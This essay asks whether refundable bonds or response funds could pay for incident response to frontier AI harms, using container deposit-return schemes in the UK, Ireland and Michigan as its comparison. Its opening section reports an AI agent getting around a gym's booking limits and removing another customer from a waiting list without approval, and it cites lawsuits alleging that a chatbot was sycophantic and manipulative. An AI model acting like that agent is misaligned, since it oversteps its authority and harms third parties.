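# Deposit-return schemes and refundable bonds on AI deployments: could they pay for incident response?

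## Harm after release and the ways to pay for it in advance

A refundable bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a company posts before it starts a risky activity. The company gets it back if it meets set conditions and forfeits some or all of it if it does not. Governments require such bonds for mines and oil wells so that money is available to clean up the site if the owner goes bankrupt or walks away. Deposit-return schemes apply a similar idea on a smaller scale, adding a few cents to the price of a drink and repaying them when shoppers return the empty container.

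A government could demand a similar bond from the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The case for a bond starts from the fact that harm turns up months or years after a model's release, sometimes affecting people who never used it. Containment and repair then have to start at once, and somebody has to pay for them, usually long before any court has decided who was at fault.

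### Two incidents

In August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a man, "Andrew", who had asked an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own using websites and accounts) to book his gym classes. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, and it did, removing another customer from the queue. The Australian technology magazine Information Age reported that the agent was OpenClaw, and the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, identifies its model as Anthropic's Claude. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

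The harm was small, since one person lost a place in the queue for a fitness class, but it is still hard to say who should have paid for it. Anthropic supplied the model, OpenClaw turned it into an agent, Andrew gave the instruction, and the booking system had a flaw. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes more generally how a court can divide responsibility among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who set it to work.

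Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. The suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Ortutay, 2025, *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*). The complaints allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups, lists the survivors' alleged losses in *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). They include involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt. All of these claims remain allegations.

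The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits and put them on hold until a trial judge could take them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed suits in October, after Florida filed one in June. By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Any money the families eventually receive will come too late to have paid for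 a fix in the week the trouble began.

### Three kinds of cost

Routine monitoring means watching a deployed model for signs of trouble, such as a chatbot user talking about suicide or an agent going beyond its instructions. It costs money every month, even when nothing goes wrong. Outsiders bear some of the cost. After the gym incident, for example, ASD advised organisations that build websites and online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities, and warned that agents might find and exploit such flaws quickly and at scale.

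Emergency response starts once somebody has noticed harm. In the gym case it would have meant closing the flaw, restoring the other customer's place and finding out whether other gyms ran the same software. This spending is irregular, and it cannot wait. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives an idea of the pace that lawmakers have in mind. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. (The gym incident would not have counted, since nobody was hurt. The Act's definition covers things like a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.)

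Compensation goes to the people harmed. It can be by far the largest of these sums, and it normally depends on proof of who caused what. Unlike an emergency repair, it can come late and still be worth having. Damages still help a family that wins them two years after the harm, but a security patch that arrives two years after attackers used the flaw is close to worthless.

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and repairing harm from a deployed AI system. It includes monitoring and emergency response but not compensation. The distinction matters for any bond, because a sum that would easily cover a year of monitoring might be used up by the first serious compensation claim.

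### Who holds the money, and who keeps it

There are several ways to have money ready before harm occurs. They differ in who holds the money beforehand and who keeps it if no harm occurs.

| Way to pay | Who holds the money before harm | Who keeps it if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable bond | A regulator or trustee, if the company posts cash. If a surety guarantees the bond, the company holds on to its own cash | The company, less any premium it paid the surety |
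| Levy | The public body that charges it | The public body |
| Insurance | The insurer, which collects premiums | The insurer |
| Pooled fund | A common fund that many companies pay into | The fund, which carries the balance forward |

A surety is a firm that guarantees a bond for a yearly premium. If it has to pay out, it recovers the money from the bonded company, so the company bears the loss as long as it is solvent. An insurer also charges a premium but bears the loss itself.

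Governments can require insurance as a condition of doing business, just as they can require a bond. Ships, for example, carry protection and indemnity insurance, which pays the victims of spills, collisions and injuries. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes this cover as mandatory for docking at nearly all major oil ports.

A levy is a charge that the payer never gets back. A government can use a levy to fill a pooled fund, in which one company's contribution can pay for another company's accident. A pooled fund is a response fund if its managers may spend the money on incident response before anyone has been found liable.

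AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes "catastrophe bonds" for AI, in which outside investors put up the money and the developer pays them a yearly return for taking the risk. If no catastrophe happens, the investors get their money back and the developer gets nothing. Despite the name, such a bond is a form of insurance for the developer, not a refundable deposit.

Suppose ten developers each post a refundable cash bond of $100 million with a regulator, and a monitoring team costs $30 million a year. After a year without incidents, the regulator owes the developers the full $1 billion, but if it has paid the team out of the bonds, it has $970 million. It could cover the shortfall with interest, if the rules allow that, or with money that developers forfeit. But forfeits come in when things have gone badly, and a bond that works well as an incentive produces few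 of them. A nonrefundable levy of $3 million a year per developer would pay for the team.

Bottle deposit schemes have the same problem, since the deposit is refunded for every container that comes back. A bond on AI therefore raises the question of whether a refundable charge can also fund work that must go on whether or not the charge is refunded.

### The judgment-proof problem

One reason for companies to pay in advance is that courts can take a long time to make them pay after harm occurs. Another is that a court cannot collect more than a company has.

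Suppose a company worth $50 million sells a product that might cause $1 billion of harm. If it does, the company loses its $50 million and the victims go without the other $950 million. The owners lose the same $50 million whether the harm comes to $60 million or $1 billion, so they have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger accident than the smaller one. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and liability does not fully deter such a company.

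A bond ensures that the posted sum is still there when someone needs it, even if the company has by then closed or spent all its other money. It does not cover harm beyond that sum.

The largest frontier AI developers can clearly pay for a small loss such as a cancelled gym booking, and probably for many wrongful death judgments, but they may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July that has not become law, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company could therefore qualify as large with three-year revenue of about a twentieth of the property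 damage that the bill treats as catastrophic. Such a company might also hold a lot of investors' cash, but it would be spending it quickly, and the cash might be gone before a court judgment arrived.

Contracts can make things worse by shifting responsibility to those least able to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), says that frontier developers use business contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the underlying model. This is an advocate's account, but developers have an obvious incentive to do this.

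The Institute also argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking inside the software. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, but he expected negligence suits to push companies towards better testing. If Lior and Calo are right, the case for a bond depends less on the difficulty of proving fault than on delay and the risk that companies run out of money. A bond would not remove that difficulty anyway, because somebody would still have to decide when to release the money.

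### Hosted and open-weight models

The effectiveness of an emergency response depends heavily on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, and users reach it over the internet. If it starts causing harm, the developer can change it, restrict it or switch it off for everybody at once. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because the developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If it starts causing harm, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but cannot recall the copies they already have.

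The comparison with bottles is strained for open-weight models. Returning a bottle keeps it from becoming litter, and withdrawing a hosted model is roughly similar, although it doesn't undo harm already done. If Anthropic had withdrawn Claude on the day of the gym incident, the other customer would still have been off the waiting list. Returning one copy of an open-weight model leaves all the other copies in place. Most of the response then has to happen among the people and systems that the model might harm, and the developer may have no better access to them than anyone else.

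Current legislation mostly does not distinguish between hosted and downloadable models at the moment of release. The RAISE Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", which covers both a paid online service and a free download. If a bond were due on deployment in this sense, both kinds of developer would owe it at release, although only the developer running the online service could still turn the model off.

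### Whether any law requires a bond

As of early December 2026, no law appears to require AI developers to post a refundable bond before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, including six US state bills and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Many also require incident reports, but a bond is not among the common requirements. California's vetoed 2024 bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that provision.

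A tracker that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August lists one enacted federal AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Steptoe's list is selective and CSIS looked at nine frameworks, so both could have missed a bond rule in a smaller jurisdiction.

Existing laws mostly collect money after something has gone wrong, and the amounts are small. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that S.B. 53, the law California passed after the veto, does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives victims no new right to sue.

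The same Act also contains the nearest thing to a payment in advance. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must pay pro rata shares of the state's cost of administering the law, and may not deploy a frontier model in New York without paying. The payment is a condition of release, as a bond would be, but it is a levy because it is not refunded. It funds work such as receiving and reviewing incident reports, and does not change who bears the cost of containing an incident or compensating its victims.

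## How a container deposit is charged, refunded and collected

Shoppers in many countries already pay a refundable deposit when they buy a drink. England, Scotland and Northern Ireland plan to start a deposit-return scheme in October 2027, with a 20p deposit on plastic bottles and metal cans that hold between 150 millilitres and 3 litres. Wales is planning its own scheme, which will also take glass. The scheme operator, which collects deposits, reimburses refunds and keeps the accounts, is Exchange for Change, a not-for-profit organisation led by the drinks and retail industries. The start date could still slip. In September 2026 the trade news site Letsrecycle reported, in *Government considered delaying DRS to ease burden on supermarkets*, that the government had considered delaying or pausing the scheme as part of a possible deal with supermarkets.

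### Following 20p through the scheme

The rules for England and Northern Ireland are in *The Deposit Scheme for Drinks Containers (England and Northern Ireland) Regulations 2025*. Scotland has separate legislation but the same operator. The deposit on a bottle of cola changes hands five times, or more if the producer sells to the shop through a wholesaler.

| What happens | Who pays the 20p | Who receives it | Who is 20p short afterwards |
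|---|---|---|---|
| The producer supplies the bottle | Producer | Scheme operator | Producer |
| A shop buys it for resale | Shop | Producer | Shop |
| A customer buys it | Customer | Shop | Customer |
| The customer returns it empty | Return point | Customer | Return point |
| The operator collects the empty bottle | Scheme operator | Return point | Nobody |

The producer goes without the 20p only briefly, and perhaps not at all. The operator sets the dates on which producers pay, and if the shop pays its bill before then, the producer holds the 20p until that date.

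A shop has to fund the deposit on each drink until the drink is sold. With 3,000 bottles and cans in stock, it has £600 tied up in deposits. The shop recovers this money by passing the charge on to its customers, so Re-turn's *Managing the Transition Period Payment of Handling Fees*, a guide from the operator of the Irish scheme, is right to tell retailers that they break even overall.

Customers don't get their deposit back until they return the bottle, and some will never get it back. A person who puts the bottle in their recycling bin at home loses the deposit, even though the bottle hasn't become litter. Several readers complained about this in comments on *Introducing the deposit return scheme for drinks containers* (Shehab, 2025), a blog post from the UK's environment department. One reader, who has several disabilities and orders all their shopping online, expected to lose nearly £10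 a week. Retailers can offer to collect empties from people's homes, but they don't have to.

The return point, usually a shop, pays the customer and then waits for the operator to pay it back. The length of that wait had not been settled when Exchange for Change confirmed the 20p deposit in April 2026. For an earlier Scottish plan, the Association of Convenience Stores told shops in its *DRS Scotland FAQs* to expect their money after seven days if staff took the containers by hand, and after up to 30 days if a machine did. At 20p each, a shop that refunds 2,000 containers a week pays out £400 a week, so with a 30-day wait it would be owed about £1,700 at any time.

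The operator is the only party that is never out of pocket for the 20p deposit. It receives the money from the producer and holds it until it reimburses the return point. If nobody returns the bottle, the operator keeps the money and can spend it on running the scheme.

### The handling fee

A shop that takes back bottles also has to count them, store them and clean up any leaks. The operator therefore pays return points a handling fee for each container, on top of the 20p. It has to consider the cost of machines, staff time and floor space when setting the fee.

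ACS's *Deposit Return Scheme Guidance for Convenience Stores* (2026) lists what shops will be paid for the containers they take back. A shop that takes them back by hand will get 3p for each. A shop with a reverse vending machine, which takes in empties and pays out refunds, will get 5p for each of the first 225,000 containers in a year and 1.3p for each one after that. A shop that collects 300,000 a year by machine would earn £11,250 on the first 225,000 and £975 on the rest.

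Shops and the operator disagree about whether this fee is enough. ACS estimates that a machine costs more than £10,000 a year to provide, according to Scottish Local Retailer's *DRS operator fees confirmed ahead of 2027 launch*, so a shop would need at least 4,000 returns a week to break even. Exchange for Change recommends a machine to any shop that gets more than 2,000 a week, but at 2,000 the fee comes to £5,200 a year, about half of ACS's estimate. It has proposed grants of £6,000 over three years for small independent shops, which would cover less than half of the remaining gap. ACS represents the shops and wants a higher fee, so its estimate may be high. The operator has promised to review the fee before the launch and every year after it.

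The deposit on a returned bottle cannot fund the handling fee, because the customer gets all 20p back. The operator must cover the 3p or 5p fee from unclaimed deposits, sales of scrap plastic and metal, or a separate fee on producers. Retail Gazette's *'Not just a packaging issue'* (2026) reports that producers will not pay the producer fee for the first 15 months.

### Why 20p

A deposit has to be large enough that people bother to return the container and small enough that they will pay it at the till. Exchange for Change tested how consumers would respond to deposits of 10p to 30p. Resource Media's *Exchange for Change confirms flat 20p deposit for UK DRS* reports that anything under 15p looked unlikely to achieve the scheme's target of a 90% return rate in its third year, and that 30p risked costing shoppers too much up front. The flat 20p deposit will add £4.80 to the price of a 24-can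 pack, whereas 30p would have added £7.20.

The test was a survey, so it is only a rough guide to what people will do for 20p. The board also looked at existing schemes. According to a summary of its reasoning by the sandwich trade association BSA, comparable schemes with return rates above 90% charge deposits equivalent to 20p to 25p. Even so, only a majority of the board backed 20p at the recommendation stage, and the Food and Drink Federation acknowledges in *Deposit Level and Structure Announced by Exchange for Change* (2026) that some of the evidence was not definitive.

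The board also chose a single deposit for all container sizes, whereas the Republic of Ireland charges more for large bottles. Supporters of a larger deposit pointed out that large bottles use more plastic. But about 85% of the containers in the UK scheme hold 500 millilitres or less, and people often drink from those on the move, so they are the most likely to become litter. A lower deposit on them would have weakened the incentive where the scheme needs it most. A single rate is also easier for shops to explain and for staff to add up.

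Under the 2025 Regulations, the refund is the deposit at the time of sale or at the time of return, whichever is higher. If the operator raised the deposit from 20p to 25p, anyone returning a can bought before the change would get back 5p more than they had paid, and the operator would have to cover the difference.

### Whoever brings it back gets the money

The refund goes to whoever returns the container, even if someone else bought it. Shehab confirms that people will need no receipt and can return containers they find.

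Recording who bought each bottle and paying only that person would cost far more than 20p a time, and it would remove one of the scheme's main strengths. If a buyer drops a can in a park, they lose 20p and somebody else can earn it by picking the can up. Litter pickers can make money this way, and so can charities and sports clubs that organise collections. One reader who already collects cans from the street commented under Shehab's post that the scheme would bring in a better income.

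Buyers pay a container deposit in advance, and it is refunded only if somebody returns the container, so nobody has to find out who littered. To fine someone for littering, an official has to catch them doing it or prove afterwards that they did.

Collectors cannot always claim a refund. A shop may refuse a container that is dirty, damaged or not empty, which rules out many of those found in gutters. It may also refuse a person who brings far more containers than a customer would normally buy at once. A football club with 800 cans from a Saturday clean-up may therefore have to find a large return point or split the cans between several shops.

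Early evidence suggests that deposit schemes reduce litter. Convenience Store, a trade magazine, reports an analysis by Reloop, which promotes such schemes. The analysis cites an Irish survey that found 30% less litter from drinks cans and 20% less from plastic bottles after the country's scheme began in February 2024. Shehab adds that the number of drinks containers on Latvia's Baltic coast fell by half within two years of the scheme's launch there. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may explain some of the fall, but it is hard to think of another reason for people to start picking up cans in particular.

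### Checking the container

The operator pays a refund to anyone who returns a valid container, so it must check that a producer paid a deposit on the container and that nobody has already claimed the refund.

Barcodes prevent most refund claims on containers that never carried a deposit. Producers have to register a barcode for every product in the scheme, and GS1 UK's *Exchange for Change update puts DRS barcode readiness on the agenda* explains that all existing barcodes will have to change. GS1 UK has an interest in this work because it issues the numbers behind British barcodes, but the reason for the change is sound. If cans sold in 2026 and 2028 had the same barcode, people could claim 20p on the older cans even though nobody had paid a deposit on them.

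But someone could easily copy a valid barcode and stick it on a jam jar, so reverse vending machines also check the container's shape and weight and test it for metal. Sousa (2026), in *Exchange for Change publishes DRS material specification ahead of 2027 launch*, reports that these checks must together be at least 95% accurate.

Every can of the same cola has the same barcode, so the barcode can't show whether a particular can has already been redeemed. The machine therefore crushes each container as soon as it accepts it, which Resource Futures' *Evaluation of digital technology in a deposit return scheme* (2022) describes as a protection against repeat claims. Under the UK rules, a "smart bin", which scans containers but doesn't crush them, counts as a manual return point and earns the shop 3p instead of 5p.

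Where there is no machine, shop staff scan the containers and put them in labelled bags, which go to a counting centre. The centre checks the shop's claims as well as the customer's, since a shop could otherwise claim for containers it never received. To protect the refund vouchers that machines issue, ACS advises shops to make each one unique and valid only once.

### How people cheat

The simplest fraud is to buy or collect containers where there is no deposit and redeem them where there is one. California has had a lot of trouble with this. It charges a deposit of five or ten cents, and neighbouring Arizona and Nevada charge none.

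Paben (2016), in *Massive California beverage container fraud case leads to prison time*, describes how the owner of an Arizona company hired truckers to bring used containers from other states into California over three years ending in 2007. The owner pleaded guilty to two counts of fraud, each worth $4.24 million, and to attempting to obtain another $15.7 million. A court sentenced the owner to five years in prison, nine years after the scheme ended. At five cents each, $4.24 million is the refund on about 85 million containers. Fraud on this scale depends on return points that take containers by the truckload, because nobody could have fed that many into a supermarket machine one at a time.

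It may also depend on the people who run them. In 2023 California charged eight members of a family that ran recycling centres with bringing in 178 tons of containers from Arizona, according to *Family Charged in $7.6 Million Bottle-and-Can Recycling Scheme* (2023), an announcement by CalRecycle, the state's recycling agency. Officials of another recycling company were convicted after it claimed refunds using thousands of invented weight tickets, Resource Recycling (2024) reports. In a third case, Waste Today describes allegations that a group sold containers back into the system after they had already been redeemed, which crushing at the return point is meant to prevent.

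Recycling fraud costs California an estimated $40 million to $200 million a year (Fortune, 2023). Such a wide range suggests that nobody knows the actual figure. With each false refund, the operator pays out a deposit it never received, using money that other customers paid in.

The UK scheme will count individual containers, which should make invented claims harder, but it has its own weak points. Exchange for Change will let producers use international barcodes if they pay a surcharge, and a can with such a barcode might come from a country where nobody paid a UK deposit. The UK also shares a land border with the Republic of Ireland, whose scheme has different deposits. According to FDF, the operator thinks cross-border fraud is limited at present, even though drinks already carry a deposit in the Republic but not in Northern Ireland. Producers could also cheat by reporting fewer sales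 than they made. They must keep sales records for seven years, and the operator must inform the authorities if it believes a producer has given it false figures.

### How many containers come back

Reloop's *Global Deposit Book*, updated in December 2026, gives a median return rate of 88% for European schemes. Where the deposit is at least €0.11 (about 10p), the median is 90%. Schemes that take containers back in shops have a median return rate nearly 30 percentage points higher than those that rely on depots.

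These figures are associations, and they overlap. A scheme may have a high deposit, use shops as return points and be in a country where people were already keen recyclers, and comparing medians can't separate these three factors. The group with deposits of at least €0.11 also includes much larger deposits, so it does not show that 10p would be enough in Britain.

Reloop is not neutral either. Its *Year in review 2025* (2026) refers to "the policies we helped shape", and the supporters of its *Global Deposit Book* include scheme operators and makers of reverse vending machines, who gain when a country adopts a scheme with machines in shops. This is a reason to be careful with the explanations that accompany the return rates, though it doesn't make the rates themselves wrong.

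The finding about shops is still plausible. In the research BSA summarises, half of 1,651 respondents named a lack of convenient return points as a main barrier, and people were willing to travel no more than ten minutes. Under the UK rules, most grocers that sell drinks must take containers back, but urban shops with less than 100 square metres of retail space are exempt.

The 90% target also makes the scheme's effect look larger than it is. Shehab puts sales in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland at 25 billion containers a year, of which 6.5 billion go to waste. The other 18.5 billion, or 74%, do not. If the scheme reached 90% and all the missing containers went to waste, 2.5 billion would still be wasted each year, 4 billion fewer than now. Customers would have to return 22.5 billion containers, most of which they would have recycled anyway, in order to save those 4 billion. (The saving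 would be somewhat larger if people put some of the missing containers in their recycling bins at home.)

### Why bottles suit a deposit

Bottles are cheap and easy to count. Nearly everyone can afford a 20p deposit, and a machine can check each container in a moment for a fee of at most a quarter of the deposit. If each check required an expert, the scheme would cost more than the litter does.

The bottle is also returned at a clear moment, when the machine crushes it. After that it can't become litter, and nobody will have a reason to ask the customer to repay the 20p a year later.

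Each unreturned bottle does a small and roughly equal amount of harm. A flat 20p deposit is therefore good enough, and a scheme can still count as a success if one container in ten is never returned.

Frontier AI models meet these conditions poorly. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, and harm that a hosted model has already done may come to light only after the model is withdrawn. The harm also varies enormously between cases, so a 90% return rate would not be reassuring if one of the developers who lost their bonds had caused a catastrophe.

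## Where unclaimed deposits go and what they pay for

A deposit-return scheme has running costs even if every customer reclaims their deposit. The operator has to pay for handling fees, transport, sorting, and staff to keep the accounts and look for fraud. Unclaimed deposits can bring in more than either scrap sales or producer fees, but they shrink as more people return their containers.

### The operator's budget

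Suppose producers sell N containers a year with a deposit of d on each, and customers return a share r of them. For each returned container, the operator pays a handling fee h and earns m by selling the material. It also has fixed costs F, such as offices, computer systems and advertising. To break even, it needs this much from producers:

Producer fees = F + rNh − rNm − (1 − r)Nd

The first two terms are the operator's costs. The other two are its income from scrap and from unredeemed deposits.

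When one more can is returned, the operator pays out a deposit (d) it would otherwise have kept, pays the shop a handling fee (h) and gets aluminium it can sell (m). It loses d + h − m, which is 21 cents if the deposit is 20 cents, the fee 3 cents and the metal worth 2 cents. An operator could profit from extra returns only if the material were worth more than the deposit and fee together, and then people would probably already be collecting the containers for scrap.

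The formula leaves out the cost of collecting and sorting, which also rises with the number of returns. If collecting and sorting cost c per container, each extra return costs the operator d + h + c − m.

### Ireland's first year

Ireland charges a deposit of 15c on containers of up to 500 millilitres and 25c on larger ones. Customers returned 878 million containers in the scheme's first eleven months, from February to December 2024. Re-turn's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2024* gives the operator's income and spending for the year:

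| Income | €m | Spending | €m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredeemed deposits, after VAT | 66.7 | Collecting, sorting and recycling | 24.1 |
| Producer fees | 30.5 | Handling fees | 19.2 |
| Sales of material | 17.2 | Administration and advertising | 15.7 |
| | | Grants to retailers | 3.2 |
| | | Interest | 0.9 |
| Total | 114.4 | Total | 63.1 |

The operator made a surplus of €51.3 million before tax. Without the unredeemed deposits it would have lost €15.4 million.

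Customers had actually left much more than €66.7 million unclaimed at the end of the year. Before counting any of the money as income, Re-turn set aside €36.5 million for containers that it still expected people to bring back, and about €23 million for VAT, which it owes on unredeemed deposits. Together these make roughly €126 million. (The VAT bill looks high for a tax rate of 23%, apparently because it also covered the deposits that Re-turn still expected to refund.)

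The €36.5 million is an estimate that assumes people bring back the last of their containers within two months. The directors list an underestimate among the company's main risks. If the figure is too low, some of the €66.7 million still belongs to customers.

The first year, 2024, is also a poor guide to later years. Until the end of May, shops were selling off old stock that carried no deposit, so the operator collected fewer deposits than in a normal year, which reduced the amount of unclaimed money. But people took time to get used to the scheme, and their lower return rate early on increased the unclaimed amount. The rate rose from 55% in June to 68% in December.

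Re-turn's bank balance is an even worse guide. The company ended 2024 with €89.8 million in cash, but it owed much of this to customers, suppliers, the tax authorities and the bank that had lent it start-up money. Its net assets were €37.2 million.

### What happens as returns rise

Each extra return costs the operator of Ireland's deposit-return scheme an estimated 17c. The Government of Ireland reported €110 million in refunds on the first 635 million returns, an average of about 17c per container. After VAT, the operator keeps about 14c of each unclaimed deposit, which it loses if the container is returned. Dividing the 2024 totals by the number of returns gives further costs of 2.2c for handling and 2.7c for collecting and sorting, partly offset by 2c of income from the material.

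Re-turn estimates the Irish market at 1.9 billion containers a year, so each percentage-point rise in the return rate adds 19 million returns and costs about €3.2 million. The table shows a full year at three return rates, with administration costs at their 2024 level.

| Return rate | Unredeemed deposits after VAT | Cost of returns, less scrap sales | Administration | Needed from producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
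| 66% | €91m | €37m | €16m | Nothing (€38m left over) |
| 78% | €59m | €44m | €16m | €1m |
| 90% | €27m | €51m | €16m | €40m |

At a return rate of 66%, the average for the second half of 2024, unclaimed deposits cover the whole cost of the scheme and leave a surplus. At 90%, producers have to contribute €40 million a year, or about 2c per container. This calculation is rough because scrap prices vary, and the cost per container should fall somewhat as lorries and sorting plants handle more of them. But the deposit is so much larger than the other amounts that no plausible change in them would reverse the result.

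Results since 2024 fit this pattern. Returns rose to more than 1.4 billion in 2025, according to ShelfLife's *Ireland’s Deposit Return Scheme records 2.5 billion cans and bottles Re-turned* (2026). Offaly Independent's *Offaly TD challenges Re-Turn on €120m unredeemed deposits* (2026) reports that Re-turn's chief executive, Ciarán Foley, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that unredeemed deposits came to €60 million in 2025. That was a tenth less than the year before, even though the scheme ran for all of 2025 and nearly every container carried a deposit. By July 2026 the return rate had reached 78% to 79%, according to ShelfLife's *CSNA outline the ups and downs of the DRS* (2026).

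The *Annual Report 2025* of Infinitum, which operates Norway's deposit scheme, gives return rates of 93.1% for cans and 92.4% for plastic bottles. Customers returned 1.66 billion containers, leaving only about 130 million unreturned. Ireland's market is about the same size, but probably around three times as many containers went unreturned there in 2025.

Re-turn expects its income to fall. According to its accounts, cash from the early years will cover any later shortfall as the return rate approaches 90%. This is sensible for a bottle scheme, since its purpose is to get bottles back and producers can make up the difference when deposits no longer cover the costs. But the €51.3 million surplus was mostly a one-off and can't be relied on as permanent income.

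### The UK's fee holiday

The UK scheme's 15 months without producer fees will end in December 2028. After that, Exchange for Change, the scheme's operator, expects to charge 0.6p per can and 2.3p per plastic bottle until the end of 2032, as Letsrecycle reports in *Exchange For Change sets UK DRS producer fees*. It will review these rates in May 2027, before the launch, and every year after the launch.

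Exchange for Change describes the fee holiday as a way to keep costs down for businesses while they adjust. Apart from borrowing, its only sources of money during the holiday are scrap and unredeemed deposits. The timing makes sense if unredeemed deposits are meant to cover much of the cost. The return rate will almost certainly be lowest in the first year or so, and the fees will start as the scheme approaches its third year, when the return rate is supposed to reach 90%.

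With 25 billion containers a year and a 20p deposit on each, every percentage point of containers that people don't return leaves £50 million a year unclaimed, before any VAT. A 70% return rate would leave £1.5 billion unclaimed, and a 90% rate would leave £500 million. The projected producer fees would raise between £150 million, if every container were a can, and £575 million, if every one were a plastic bottle. So even if the scheme meets its target, customers who don't return their containers may well pay more towards it than the drinks industry does.

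In its announcement of the fees, Exchange for Change did not set a share of costs for unredeemed deposits to cover. If the return rate rises faster than the organization expects, it will have less money than planned and may have to raise the fees early.

### Michigan's contaminated sites

In Ireland and the UK, unclaimed deposits stay inside the scheme, while Michigan spends most of them outside it. Michigan has a 10-cent deposit, and a drinks company that collects more in deposits than it refunds (an "underredeemer" in state law) must pay the difference to the state treasury.

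The Michigan Legislature's *Beverage Containers (Excerpt)* sets out how the treasury must divide unclaimed deposits each year. The first $1 million goes to the state police, who enforce the deposit law. Of the rest, 75% goes to a fund for cleaning up and redeveloping contaminated land, and 25% goes to retailers, in proportion to the number of empties they handle. The payments to the police stop if their fund ends a year with more than $3 million in it, and start again when it falls below $2 million.

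In 2024, companies in Michigan collected $391.6 million in deposits and refunded $275.7 million, or 70.4%, according to the Michigan Department of Treasury's *Bottle Deposit Data By Year*. Companies that collected more than they refunded owed the state $116.4 million. From that money, the police received their $1 million, and the treasury repaid a small sum to companies that had refunded more than they collected. Retailers got $28.8 million of the remainder, and the cleanup fund got about $86.4 million.

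The cleanup fund used to get far less because the refund rate averaged 96% from 1990 to 2019. The rate had been falling for several years before the pandemic, then dropped by almost 16 percentage points in 2020 and has not recovered.

| Year | Deposits refunded | To the cleanup fund | To retailers | Retailers' share per container returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 98.2% | $6.7m | $2.2m | 0.05 cents |
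| 2019 | 88.7% | $32.3m | $10.7m | 0.3 cents |
| 2020 | 73.0% | $81.0m | $27.2m | 0.9 cents |
| 2024 | 70.4% | $86.4m | $28.8m | 1.0 cent |

Michigan's cleanup fund received about 13 times as much in 2024 as in 2007 because people were returning fewer bottles. The amount of contaminated land had not grown to match, and the fund's income would fall again if people returned more of their bottles. Unclaimed deposits are an odd way to pay for long-term work on polluted sites, and they would be just as odd for a response fund that had to pay a permanent team of AI investigators.

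Retailers have a similar problem, because the state pays them more when they take back fewer containers. In 2007 they took back about 4 billion containers and shared $2.2 million, or about a twentieth of a cent per container. In 2024 they took back 2.8 billion and shared $28.8 million, or about one cent per container.

In 1992 nothing was left over, because companies refunded 100.4% of the deposits they collected, $1.5 million more than they took in. Some customers may have returned containers bought the year before, but the treasury also warns that it does not adjust its figures for containers bought outside Michigan and returned there illegally. The true return rate for containers sold in Michigan was therefore probably lower than the published rate, in other years as well as 1992.

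The state still received $8.1 million that year because it settles with each company separately. Some companies had collected that much more in deposits than they refunded, while others had refunded about $9.6 million more than they collected. A single national operator such as Re-turn would have had to bear the net loss itself and would have had no unredeemed deposits to spend.

False refunds also explain why the police are paid first from unclaimed deposits. Every container that someone smuggles in and redeems takes 10 cents that would otherwise go to cleanup and retailers. The police budget pays for itself if it prevents 10 million false refunds a year, less than 0.4% of the refunds that companies paid in 2024.

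### Who gains when people don't return their bottles

An operator that keeps unredeemed deposits has a conflict of interest, because it runs the network people use to get their money back and is better off when they don't use it. It could put machines in inconvenient places, take a long time to repair them, reject slightly dented cans, or pay shops so little that they treat returns as a nuisance. Each of these would save it money on both the service and refunds.

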